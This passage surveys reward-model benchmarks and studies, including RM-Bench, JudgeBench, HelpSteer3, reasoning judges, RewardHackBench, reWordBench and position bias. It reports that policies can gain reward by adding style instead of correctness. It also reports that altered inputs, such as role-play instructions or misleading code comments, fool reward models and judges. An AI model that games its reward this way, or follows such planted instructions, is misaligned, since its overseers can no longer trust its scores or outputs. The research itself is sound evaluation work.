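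Every answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles: short, long, and long with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists). *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of prompts at 1,327. Each prompt has three correct and three flawed answers, which allows nine comparisons. In the three easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in the three normal ones the styles match, and in the three hard ones the flawed answer is more elaborate. "Hard" therefore describes the style of the answers, not the difficulty of the question.

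A made-up example shows how a scorer that rewards style fails. A user asks which vitamin the skin makes in sunlight. The correct answer is vitamin D, and the flawed answer differs only in naming vitamin E. Suppose a scalar model gives 1.0 point for the right vitamin and 1.2 points for each step up in style. The table shows the correct answer's score minus the flawed answer's score.

| | Flawed, short | Flawed, long | Flawed, long with Markdown |
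|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1.0 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Correct, long | +2.2 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Correct, long with Markdown | +3.4 | +2.2 | +1.0 |

The model gets every easy and normal comparison right and every hard one wrong, although it always gives credit for the right vitamin. A policy trained with it would earn more reward by adding headings than by correcting the vitamin. A high score on the hard level means little unless the easy score is also high, because a model can have the opposite bias. One 13-billion-parameter model trained by DPO scores 69.6 on the hard level and 53.6 on the easy one, which suggests that it favours short answers.

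Papers average RM-Bench scores either over all items or over the four domains (chat, mathematics, code and safety). The item average tends to be higher, apparently because code, where most models do worst, has relatively few items. The difference can reach nearly 4 points, more than many reported gains.

JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers by GPT-4o and 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The label depends only on which answer is objectively correct, so a messy program that passes its tests is preferred to a tidy one that fails. The percentages below fit the GPT-4o set, which has 154 items on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. With 350 items, an overall score near 73% has a standard error of more than 2 points.

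### HelpSteer3 and its two reward models

For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA collected 40,476 preferences between answers by 17 language models. About 46% concern general requests, and the rest cover science and mathematics (12%), code (22%) and conversations in 13 languages other than English (20%). More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who worked on the three specialised parts needed a relevant degree, work experience in software or fluency in the language. As with HelpSteer2, the researchers kept the three judgments per pair that agreed most closely.

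They trained scalar models on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss. Their generative model reads one or two answers, writes an analysis, gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and, for a pair, adds a ranking from 1 ("response 1 is much better") to 6 ("response 2 is much better"). GRPO trains it with this reward:

$$R = -100\, I_{\text{format}} - \big(|p_1 - h_1| + |p_2 - h_2| + |p_r - h_r|\big)$$

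Here $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_r$ are the human scores and ranking, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_r$ are the model's, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format. Suppose the human scores are 4 and 2 and the human ranking is 2. A model judgment of 5, 2 and 1 gets a reward of −2, while a judgment of 2, 4 and 5, which picks the wrong answer, gets −7.

The generative recipe failed on the 70B chat model, so the researchers switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which NVIDIA had derived from the 70B model and then trained on reasoning tasks. The tables compare models trained on the same parts of the data, where "English" means the general, science and code parts.

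| RM-Bench | Overall | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Math | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar 70B, multilingual | 82.4 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 |
| Generative 49B, multilingual | 84.2 | 90.7 | 86.7 | 75.1 | 77.2 | 91.9 | 74.7 | 92.9 |
| Scalar 70B, English | 79.9 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 71.1 | 75.4 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 90.4 |
| Generative 49B, English | 82.8 | 90.5 | 85.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 90.4 |
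| Scalar 70B, all data | 78.5 | 89.4 | 84.3 | 71.9 | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 |
| Generative 49B, all data | 82.7 | 91.2 | 85.7 | 71.2 | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 |
| Generative 70B, all data | 72.5 | 83.9 | 75.9 | 57.6 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 61.0 | 91.4 |

| JudgeBench | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar 70B, multilingual | 66.2 | 71.4 | 82.1 | 59.5 | 69.4 |
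| Generative 49B, multilingual | 64.9 | 74.5 | 87.5 | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| Scalar 70B, English | 70.8 | 76.5 | 82.1 | 66.7 | 73.7 |
| Generative 49B, English | 67.5 | 71.4 | 83.9 | 85.7 | 73.4 |
| Scalar 70B, all data | 63.0 | 69.4 | 82.1 | 71.4 | 68.9 |
| Generative 49B, all data | 71.4 | 73.5 | 87.5 | 76.2 | 75.1 |
| Generative 70B, all data | 54.5 | 45.9 | 69.6 | 45.2 | 53.4 |

The best generative model beats the best scalar model by 1.8 points on RM-Bench and by 1.4 points, or five items, on JudgeBench. The generative models' advantage comes from mathematics and code. They do no better in chat, and the scalar model leads by 9 points with multilingual data. Averaging 32 judgments per item raises the best generative scores to 85.5 on RM-Bench and 78.6 on JudgeBench.

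The hard-level scores of the scalar and generative models may not be directly comparable. The generative models' scores on the three difficulty levels average to their overall scores, but the scalar models' average is higher than their overall scores, which suggests that the researchers averaged the scalar models' difficulty scores over items instead of domains. A separate test of style in the same paper gives the scalar models' win rates for each hard pairing, which average 78.3 for the multilingual model and 63.5 for the English one. By these averages, the multilingual scalar model still beats its generative counterpart on the hard level by about 3 points, while the English scalar model trails its counterpart by about 9.

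The style test also resembles the vitamin example. When both answers are short, the English scalar model picks the correct one 84.6% of the time. Lengthening only the flawed answer lowers this to 59.8%, and then adding Markdown to that answer lowers it to 54.9%. With the same changes, the multilingual model's accuracy falls from 84.7% to 78.3% and then to 76.7%.

### What was not matched

The two designs differ in more than their output. The generative model started from a smaller 49B base that could already reason at length, and it was trained on helpfulness scores as well as preferences. The paper reports no scalar model built on that base, so its results don't show how much of the advantage in mathematics and code comes from the base.

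The last rows of the tables compare the designs using the same base model and preference pairs. With all the data and the 70B chat model, the scalar design scores 78.5 on RM-Bench and 68.9 on JudgeBench, while the generative design scores 72.5 and 53.4. The generative 70B model gets fewer than half of JudgeBench's reasoning and coding items right. Using the reasoning base with the generative recipe adds 10 points on RM-Bench and 22 on JudgeBench, much more than the final gap between the designs.

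The researchers trained policies only with scalar models because they thought generative ones would need too much compute for reinforcement learning. They started every policy from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained it with the REINFORCE variant that had worked well with HelpSteer2. Besides Arena Hard, the table includes MT-Bench (80 two-turn conversations) and WildBench (1,024 requests from real users).

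| Reward model | RM-Bench hard | JudgeBench | Arena Hard | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | | | 62.4 | 8.29 | 52.5 |
| English scalar | 71.1 | 73.7 | 87.0 | 9.24 | 60.0 |
| Combined model of 2024 | 48.0 | 66.9 | 80.7 | 9.04 | 58.9 |
| Multilingual scalar | 80.0 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 8.81 | 55.5 |

The reward model with the best hard score produced the weakest of the three policies. Resistance to style may still be useful, since each policy trained on prompts from its own reward model's training data, and the English run lasted 430 steps while the multilingual one lasted 90. The language models that judge the policies may also favour long answers. When asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation, the policy from the English reward model wrote a tutorial with headings, software recommendations and composing tips, while the policy from the multilingual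 reward model wrote the tune and one short explanation.

### Reasoning on and off in the same model

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, come closer to a matched test of written reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 20,000 preference pairs. In the first stage, the model learned to name the better answer with its first token. In the second, the researchers added the word "tie" to the end of the prompt, which makes the model reason before its verdict, and trained this mode by GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a broken format. The same weights can then judge in both ways. These are the 8B model's scores on RM-Bench:

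| | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 82.7 | 75.7 | 64.9 | 93.1 | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| Verdict after reasoning | 83.9 | 89.4 | 75.8 | 94.5 | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| Gain | 1.2 | 13.7 | 10.9 | 1.4 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 5.9 |

Reasoning helped most on tasks where a judge can check an answer by working through it. It barely helped in chat, and its gain was smallest on the hard level. Wu and colleagues open their paper with the opposite pattern, in which generative models do better on hard items and scalar models on easy ones, but the models they compare have different base models and training data.

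With reasoning, the 8B model's JudgeBench score rose from 65.1 to 72.4. It improved on the reasoning items (58.6 to 77.6) and on coding (67.9 to 81.0) but fell slightly on knowledge (62.6 to 61.9), where the 4B model lost more than 5 points. Thinking for longer is unlikely to supply a fact the model does not know. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model not trained as a judge, shows a similar pattern in the same results. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high lifted its JudgeBench score from 74.8 to 86.2 and gave it a perfect score on coding, but its knowledge score rose only from 63.0 to 67.5.

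On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected 25.7% of the 8B model's verdicts but changed 18.1% from right to wrong. The comparison is also uneven, because the reasoning mode received 400 steps of reinforcement learning after the first stage. That extra training hardly changed the immediate verdicts, so it did not simply improve the model's judgment in general.

With enough data, a scalar model on the same base can make up part of the difference. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 20 million preferences, scores 73.4 on JudgeBench and 82.6 on RM-Bench. The reasoning model, trained on a thousandth of the data, scores 72.4 and 88.2. The 88.2 is an average over items, though, and the model's average over the four domains is 85.9.

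### Structured reasoning and the base model it needs

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that judges spread their attention over too many criteria and so examine none of them closely. Their branch-and-rethink model judges in two turns. It first picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes suspected problems, then rereads the answers with those notes in the second turn. On RM-Bench it picked 2.5 criteria on average and chose "implementation capability" for 94% of the code items. GRPO gives both turns the same reward, based on the final verdict and the format.

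The 8B and 14B versions, both built on Qwen3, score 85.0 and 85.9 on RM-Bench. Removing the second turn lowered the 14B model's score by 3.7 points on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Replacing the notes from the first turn with a general instruction to reconsider lowered scores by up to 2.8 points. Adding a third and fourth turn made scores worse, perhaps because the model began to find errors that did not exist. Rewarding the model for predicting preference strength also gave worse results than rewarding only the correct choice, although the HelpSteer3 generative model learned from graded scores.

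Jiao and colleagues conclude from older judges that reasoning clearly helps only above 14 billion parameters. Their main evidence is RM-R1, a 2025 family of reasoning judges. Its 7B model scores 70.2 on RM-Bench, about the same as an 8B scalar model from Skywork (70.1), but averages several points lower than the Skywork model over three benchmarks. However, Jiao and colleagues' own 8B model is a counterexample to a simple size limit, as is Wu and colleagues' 4B model, which gained about 7 points on RM-Bench from reasoning.

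A model's ability to reason before it is trained as a judge seems to matter more than its size. At 14B, RM-R1 scores 76.1 when it starts from an ordinary chat model and 81.5 when it starts from one already trained to imitate a reasoning model. At 32B, the scores are 79.1 and 83.9. These results fit the failure of the 70B chat model in the HelpSteer3 experiment. Preparation also matters in small models. The 4B Qwen3 model scored 69.4 on JudgeBench when Wu and colleagues included the first training stage and 55.1 when they skipped it, because it then often failed to reach a clear verdict.

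### The cost of a judgment, and reasoning only sometimes

Jiao and colleagues timed several models on two H100 processors, and Wu and colleagues timed theirs on one A100, so the times are directly comparable only within each study.

| Model | How it judges | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7B | scalar | 0.015 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | scalar | 0.25 |
| RM-R1, 7B | reasoning, one turn | 5.1 |
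| RM-R1, 32B | reasoning, one turn | 10.3 |
| Branch-and-rethink, 8B | reasoning, two turns | 9.5 |
| Branch-and-rethink, 14B | reasoning, two turns | 15.9 |
| Fast-slow Qwen3, 8B (A100) | immediate verdict | 0.12 |
| Fast-slow Qwen3, 8B (A100) | reasoning on uncertain items | 19.1 |
| Fast-slow Qwen3, 8B (A100) | always reasoning | 26.1 |

The longest of the three HelpSteer3 policy runs produced about 110,000 answers, or 55,000 pairs. Judging the pairs one at a time would take the 70B scalar model under 4 hours and the 8B branch-and-rethink model about 6 days. Parallel hardware shortens both times but doesn't change the ratio. On a machine with eight H100 processors, training on all the HelpSteer3 data took 30 hours for the scalar model and 3,264 hours for the generative model.

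The HelpSteer3 researchers therefore recommend generative models for small evaluations. Jiao and colleagues reply that a noisy reward can destabilise training, and that newer training systems score answers in the background while the policy keeps learning. Background scoring avoids the delay but still requires the same computation, and neither group trained a policy with a generative model to test whether the extra accuracy justifies it.

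Hybrid models try to reduce computation by reasoning only on uncertain items. Wu and colleagues measure uncertainty by the gap between the probabilities of the letters A and B and by how much probability goes to irrelevant tokens. Their model reasons only when both measures indicate uncertainty. The 8B hybrid scores 92.0 on RewardBench, 87.9 on RM-Bench and 73.0 on JudgeBench, within 0.6 points of full reasoning on each benchmark. The uncertainty measures are fairly reliable, since only 3.8% of the immediate verdicts that the hybrid accepted were wrong, compared with about 17% of all immediate verdicts.

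The savings are modest because the hybrid still reasons on 61% of items. It uses 39% fewer tokens on RewardBench but only 6% fewer on JudgeBench, and its average judgment takes over 100 times as long as an immediate verdict. Using the gap between A and B alone would save 37% of the tokens on RM-Bench but lower accuracy by 1 point.

*Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) detects uncertainty by sampling. The model gives five quick answers and accepts the majority answer if at least four agree. Otherwise it writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scorer picks the best. On RM-Bench, the method scores 70.1, 76.4 and 79.2 at 7B, 14B and 32B, compared with 70.2, 76.1 and 79.1 for the RM-R1 models on chat bases. It therefore judges essentially no more accurately than they do.

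Xue and colleagues tested a set of mathematics problems that the model had to solve, and 58% needed no long reasoning. The average time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, or about 35%, although they report a 62% saving. They did not time the judging of answer pairs. If judging resembles the fast-slow experiment, the time saved on items like those in JudgeBench would be much smaller.

### Replacing the score with a distribution

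Diffusion reward models generate a distribution of rewards without writing out any reasoning. Wang and colleagues froze an existing 8B scalar reward model and replaced its output layer with a small network of 12 million parameters. The network starts from random numbers and removes noise in ten steps, guided by the frozen model's representation of the answer, to produce 19 marks for qualities such as helpfulness. Repeating this 32 times gives a distribution of rewards, and their average is the score.

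Some reward models predict a distribution of scores because people disagree about how helpful an answer is. In HelpSteer2, several people rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and their ratings differed by at least 2 points for 43% of answers. A distribution can show such a split as two peaks, which a single score can't do.

The researchers compared their diffusion model with ArmoRM, a scalar model trained on the same ratings and, they say, built on the same base. The diffusion model scored 68.8 to ArmoRM's 67.7 on RM-Bench and 58.6 to 53.2 on JudgeBench. But the base's original scalar output layer scored 71.7 on RM-Bench, so replacing it made the model worse at spotting subtle errors. On JudgeBench the original layer scored 56.6, within the margin of error of the new one. Scoring an answer takes 64 milliseconds instead of 39.

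They also trained three policies with PPO from the same 8B model, each with a different reward model. On MT-Bench, scored here out of 100, the starting model scored 59.4. The policy trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8, compared with 73.6 for the original scalar model and 71.5 for ArmoRM. The gain over the original scalar model is small for a test of 80 conversations.

### What moved the hard scores

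Several of these studies change one choice and keep most others fixed. The comparisons below use the hard level of RM-Bench, and the averaging method is the same within each row.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Data: code part to multilingual part of HelpSteer3 | scalar design, Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2 to 80.0 |
| Data: HelpSteer2 to English HelpSteer3 | scalar design, Llama-3.3-70B | 64.5 to 71.1 |
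| Base: 70B chat model to 49B reasoning model | generative design, all HelpSteer3 data | 57.6 to 71.2 |
| Base: chat model to reasoning-trained model | RM-R1 recipe, 7B | 59.7 to 68.1 |
| Reasoning: off to on | Qwen3-8B, same pairs | 81.5 to 87.4 |
| Reasoning: off to on | Qwen3-4B, same pairs | 78.8 to 84.5 |

Data made the largest difference, followed by the base model. Written reasoning added about 6 points when the base model could already reason. The evidence for an effect is weakest for the form of the output. The scalar model did better in the only comparison of scalar and generative designs on the same base model, and the diffusion layer scored only a point higher on RM-Bench than a matched alternative.

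Chat scores, which most directly test resistance to style in ordinary conversation, show the same pattern. The scalar model trained on multilingual data scores 86.2 without writing any reasoning, and the Qwen3-8B model scores 82.7 when it gives its verdict immediately. The 8B branch-and-rethink model, also built on Qwen3 but trained on different data, scores 76.4 after two turns of reasoning.

It is less clear why the multilingual data works so well. The guidelines for the code part asked annotators to check for comments and good coding style, and a scalar model trained only on that part has the highest easy score (94.0) and the lowest hard score of all the HelpSteer3 models. Annotators mentioned length or detail in 38% of their reasons for code preferences and 22% of those for multilingual preferences. But the multilingual annotators wrote shorter reasons and mentioned every quality less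 often. They also worked for a different company and judged shorter answers to older prompts, and any of these differences could have weakened the link between length and preference.

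## Answers altered to mislead the reward model

RM-Bench varies only the length and formatting of its answers. Other tests make the worse answer look more authoritative or more agreeable, or reword both answers without changing which is better. A sound reward model should prefer the same answer after any of these changes.

### Legal answers with one hidden flaw

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs that each contain a sound and a flawed answer. For 784 of them, two New York attorneys wrote or revised questions and sound answers on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound answer to add one kind of flaw while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed answers are on average 1% longer, so a preference for length explains little of why a reward model would favor them. The other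 419 pairs come from the Chat Hard part of RewardBench, and their flawed answers are off topic or polished but wrong.

The researchers tested eight open scalar models on 967 held-out pairs. The table shows how often the least and most accurate models preferred the sound answer in the professional categories.

| What is wrong with the flawed answer | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Invented legal sources | 33.9 | 98.4 |
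| Needless legal jargon | 60.9 | 87.0 |
| Citations that do not support the point | 46.3 | 95.5 |
| One element of a legal test missing | 45.7 | 78.6 |
| Burden of proof on the wrong party | 87.1 | 100 |
| Reasoning bent towards the user's wishes | 51.4 | 98.6 |
| Disclaimers in place of an answer | 64.3 | 98.6 |
| Necessary caveats removed | 21.4 | 77.1 |

The best models had the most trouble with omissions. No model scored above 79% when the flawed answer left out part of a legal test or the necessary caveats, while few models missed a reversed burden of proof, which is a plain misstatement. The 3-billion-parameter GRM model preferred the answer without caveats in 79% of pairs. The jargon category is less clearly a test of correctness, because its flawed answers keep the right legal conclusion.

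Average accuracy ranged from 67.5% for a 0.6B Skywork model to 84.1% for an 8B one. Size may help within a family, since InternLM2 scored 70.0% at 1.8B and 79.9% at 20B. But differences between families can outweigh size, since a 3B Skywork model scored 82.8%, higher than the 20B InternLM2 model, which was the largest.

### Removing a direction from the output layer

A scalar model's score is $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is its internal state and $w$ the weights of its output layer. HARVE changes only $w$. For each model, the researchers picked the three or four professional categories with the lowest accuracy on a small training set. Within each category they took the pairs that had fooled the model, subtracted the internal state of the sound answer from that of the flawed one, and averaged the differences. The result is a direction that the model wrongly rewards. If $P$ projects onto the space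 these directions span, the new weights are

$$w_{new} = w - \alpha P w$$

If the flawed answers in a category of fooled training pairs led by an average of $g$ points, the edit changes that lead to $(1-\alpha)g$. With $\alpha = 1$ the two kinds of answer tie on average, and with $\alpha = 1.25$ a lead of 0.4 becomes a deficit of 0.1. The researchers chose values of $\alpha$ from 1.10 to 2.50, so the edited models give lower scores for features they used to reward.

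Accuracy on the target categories rose from 62% to 86%, averaged over the per-model results. The paper's summary gives a smaller gain of 21.1 points. Fine-tuning on the same training pairs, mixed with general preferences, reached only 70%, but that training was light, with fewer than 200 updates and the output layer frozen. In the other categories, accuracy rose by 1 point on average but fell by up to 1.9 points for three models, although the paper's text reports an improvement for all eight.

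The edit also raised average accuracy on the hard level of RM-Bench by about 5 points. RM-Mistral, which received the strongest edit, gained 21 points, while the other models changed by −0.1 to +6.5 points. Liu and colleagues did not test the easy level, so some of these gains may come from a new bias against elaborate answers. They also considered RM-Bench scores when choosing the strength of the edit.

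The directions represent more than a preference for long, polished text. Removing only a style direction, estimated from sound answers both long and short, lowered target accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest of the directions added 5.3 points, and removing both parts added 16.7. Nobody has yet trained a policy with an edited reward model. The method also requires a scalar output layer, so it does not apply directly to generative judges.

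### Same meaning, different wording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench items in 28 ways. Some changes imitate ordinary noise, such as typos or paraphrase, while others add irrelevant text or target code, mathematics or safety questions. Most apply equally to both answers. The study tested seven scalar models and three generative ones that had led the RewardBench rankings in December 2024.

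The table gives accuracy before and after some of these changes. The last two columns compare models that the company Skywork built on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Change | Seven scalar models | Three generative models | Skywork scalar, 8B | Skywork judge, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters missing from some words | 86 to 82 | 91 to 88 | 91 to 88 | 89 to 86 |
| Copy of the better answer placed before the prompt, with a note to ignore it | 86 to 66 | 93 to 82 | 91 to 82 | 92 to 79 |
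| Prompt in a simple cipher | 86 to 60 | 93 to 80 | 91 to 66 | 92 to 77 |
| Mathematics: final answers in each other's format | 88 to 78 | 92 to 81 | 95 to 73 | 95 to 80 |
| Code: added lines that never run | 88 to 33 | 98 to 64 | 93 to 15 | 97 to 62 |
| Code: misleading remarks on quality | 88 to 27 | 98 to 42 | 93 to 22 | 97 to 21 |

The generative models lost less on average, but two of them have 70 billion parameters and the largest scalar model has 27 billion. The two Skywork models share a size and base model, though their training data may differ. The judge was much less affected by the inactive code, perhaps because it could detect that the two answers now contained much the same lines, but it did no better than the other Skywork model with the misleading remarks. When the researchers added the same negative remark to both programs, accuracy barely changed in either group, so the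 models went wrong mainly when the remarks favoured one answer.

Role-play instructions can also mislead a reward model. The researchers put them before the requests in safety items, where the better answer is usually a refusal. The accuracy of Meta's Self-taught Evaluator, a 70B generative judge, fell from 91% to 8% with one set of instructions and to 12% with another. Skywork's 70B judge, also built on Llama 3.1, stayed at 89% with both. Meta's judge may have followed instructions meant for a chatbot, but the weakness is not limited to generative models. Two of the seven scalar models also fell below 50% with at least one set.

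The scalar model with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. Scores often moved a lot even when the order of the answers stayed the same, which matters for PPO and GRPO. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests for harmful shifts that don't affect accuracy. It measures how far the Bradley-Terry probability of the better answer falls after a change. If the score gap between two answers shrinks from 2.0 to 0.2, accuracy is unaffected, but the probability falls from 88% to 55%.

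Wu and colleagues also trained a more stable regression model. They paraphrased each training answer $y$ into $\tilde{y}$ and added a penalty for scoring the two differently:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the loss of accuracy on altered Chat Hard items fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Training on paraphrases also helped with other kinds of changes, but it lowered accuracy on the original items in all four RewardBench categories, by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Despite the stable model's lower benchmark scores, when each model picked the best of 64 answers, a Llama-3-70B judge preferred the stable model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons.

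### One base model, one dataset, two designs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, by Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), comes closest to a matched comparison. They trained a Bradley-Terry model and an answer-only judge from Gemma-2-9B on the same UltraFeedback preferences with the same training settings. They then tested both on RewardBench and on their own reconstruction of reWordBench, which Meta had not released.

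They also trained both designs on an enlarged dataset. For some of the added examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote answers to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. Others paired two answers with an unrelated question and labelled them a tie, which teaches a model not to reward style when neither answer is relevant.

| Gemma-2-9B model | Held-out UltraFeedback | RewardBench | Altered items |
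|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, original data | 74.6 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| Answer-only judge, original data | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, enlarged data | 74.0 | 85.5 | 69.8 |
| Answer-only judge, enlarged data | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

On the original data, the choice of design changed accuracy on altered items by 1.5 points, while the new data raised it by 8.3 points for one design and 12.7 for the other. These differences did not appear in accuracy on held-out preferences of the original kind. On RewardBench, the judge led by 5.5 points with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model but trailed by 11.8 points with Gemma-2-2B.

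No study here compared scalar models, answer-only judges and thinking judges, all trained on the same data, on the same altered items. RewardHackBench tested only scalar models, and Srivastava and colleagues did not train a thinking judge. So whether written reasoning itself protects a judge against these alterations remains untested.

### When the order decides

The order of the answers can decide a pairwise judge's verdict, but it cannot affect a scalar model's scores because a scalar model reads one answer at a time. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that judges from four model families changed their choice on 55.4% of pairs when the answers swapped places. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma.

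These rates need a baseline. Suppose a judge ignores content and picks the first answer with probability $q$. It names different winners in the two orders if it picks the first position twice or the second position twice, which happens with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

A judge that chooses at random ($q = 0.5$) therefore reverses its choice half the time, and Gemma's reversal rate of 78.8% corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.88. The rates for Llama and Qwen are below 50%, so they could come from noise alone. Averaging over both orders cancels the bias but cannot recover a preference that hardly affected the judge's choices.

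Judges trained for a subject can be biased too. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests judges on formal mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct proof 85.0% of the time when it came first and 69.7% when it came second. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model specialised in proving theorems, the figures were 94.9% and 9.8%. GPT-4o favoured the second proof instead.

Scoring one answer at a time avoids this problem, but a generative model's scores can still depend on the order of other text in its prompt. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines judges that score answers against a written rubric. Changing only the order within the rubric prompt gave a different top answer on 15% to 41% of prompts, so best-of-N would select a different answer in those cases.

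Pan and colleagues note that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, which is likely in training, where one policy writes all the answers to a prompt. One remedy they describe is to reward a judge for giving the same verdict when the answers are swapped. Reinforcement learning may also reduce the bias. The pairwise model in *Writing-Zero* (2025) at first favoured the second answer, but during training its choices moved towards an even split.

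Thinking judges can also fail to give a verdict. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a Chat Hard item that asks whether a thumb war is violent. The 7B thinking judge RRM drifted into discussing war in general, wrote that it was confused, and did not make a decision.

### Ranking models by their disagreements

Altered answers test for flaws that researchers have thought of in advance. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, let the reward models' own disagreements choose the test items. They collected five answers to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with ten scalar models, rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two models $A$ and $B$, they selected the ten answer pairs with the largest

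$$\Big|\big[s_A(a_1)-s_A(a_2)\big]-\big[s_B(a_1)-s_B(a_2)\big]\Big|$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rescaled scores. If one model scores the first answer 0.6 higher and the other scores the second 0.5 higher, the disagreement is 1.1. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged the 450 selected pairs, instead of the 10,000 in a full comparison.

Skywork's 27B model based on Gemma 2 ranked first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although it ranks much higher on RewardBench 2. A small 2023 model from OpenAssistant finished above two models in the V2 series. The rankings were stable over five runs with different prompts and answers, but much less stable when pairs were chosen at random.

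The percentages cover only pairs on which two models disagree, so they do not measure ordinary accuracy. Only one of the two models can match Claude on each pair, and the ten agreement rates average almost exactly 50%. A model that disagrees with Claude on most of these pairs may still be right on most others. The rescaling may also favour some models, because one extreme score compresses the rest of a model's scores into a narrow range. The selected pairs will then mostly be those where the other model's two scores are far apart.

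The ranking also depends on Claude's judgment of which answer is better. In several of the published examples, the losing models scored a shorter answer higher, while Claude chose a more detailed one, so a model trained not to favor long answers could lose points. But three language-processing researchers also judged 200 of the pairs, and their majority choice matched Claude's on 94.5% of them, so Claude is not alone in its preferences.

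## Does accuracy predict the trained policy? Two experiments from 2024 and their successors

In the HelpSteer3 experiment, the reward model with the best score on the hard level of RM-Bench trained the weakest of three policies. Other differences between the training runs may explain this. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had already hinted at such a result, reporting that larger reward models improved policies by up to 5% on mathematics but only marginally elsewhere.

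In October 2024, two groups tested the link between accuracy and policy quality on more reward models, keeping the rest of the training fixed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) used gold evaluators. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained nine policies and had people vote on their answers.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

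Wen and colleagues trained ten scalar reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using a Bradley-Terry loss with a small penalty on large scores. All ten used the same set of about 105,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. The researchers randomly reversed a different share of the labels for each model, so the models differed only in how many wrong labels they learned from.

Each of the ten reward models can serve as the gold evaluator, with the other nine tested against it, which gives 90 pairings. Accuracy is the share of RewardBench pairs on which the tested model and the gold evaluator prefer the same answer. The 90 pairings aren't independent, because they come from only ten models.

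Each reward model also improved the same starting policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct again, once by best-of-1,280 and once by PPO without a KL penalty. If $J$ is the average gold score of a policy's answers, the measure of success is

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{tested}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{tested}}$ the policy improved with the tested model, and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ the one improved directly with the gold evaluator. If these score 1.0, 2.4 and 3.0, the ratio is 0.7, so the tested model produced 70% of the gain achieved with the gold evaluator.

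| Link between accuracy and this ratio | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Spearman (rank) correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Average of 1/rank for the policy from the most accurate model | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The last row would be 1 if the most accurate reward model always gave the best policy, and about 0.31 if one of the nine models were picked at random. Choosing by accuracy therefore helps, more so for best-of-N than for PPO. But reward models with nearly equal accuracy gave policies of quite different quality, which is a problem for leaderboards, where the leading models are often a point or two apart.

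The correlation coefficients are uncertain. The main PPO experiment used no KL penalty and gave a Spearman correlation of 0.61. When the researchers repeated the test with several penalty settings, the correlation was 0.48 with no penalty and 0.67 with a moderate one.

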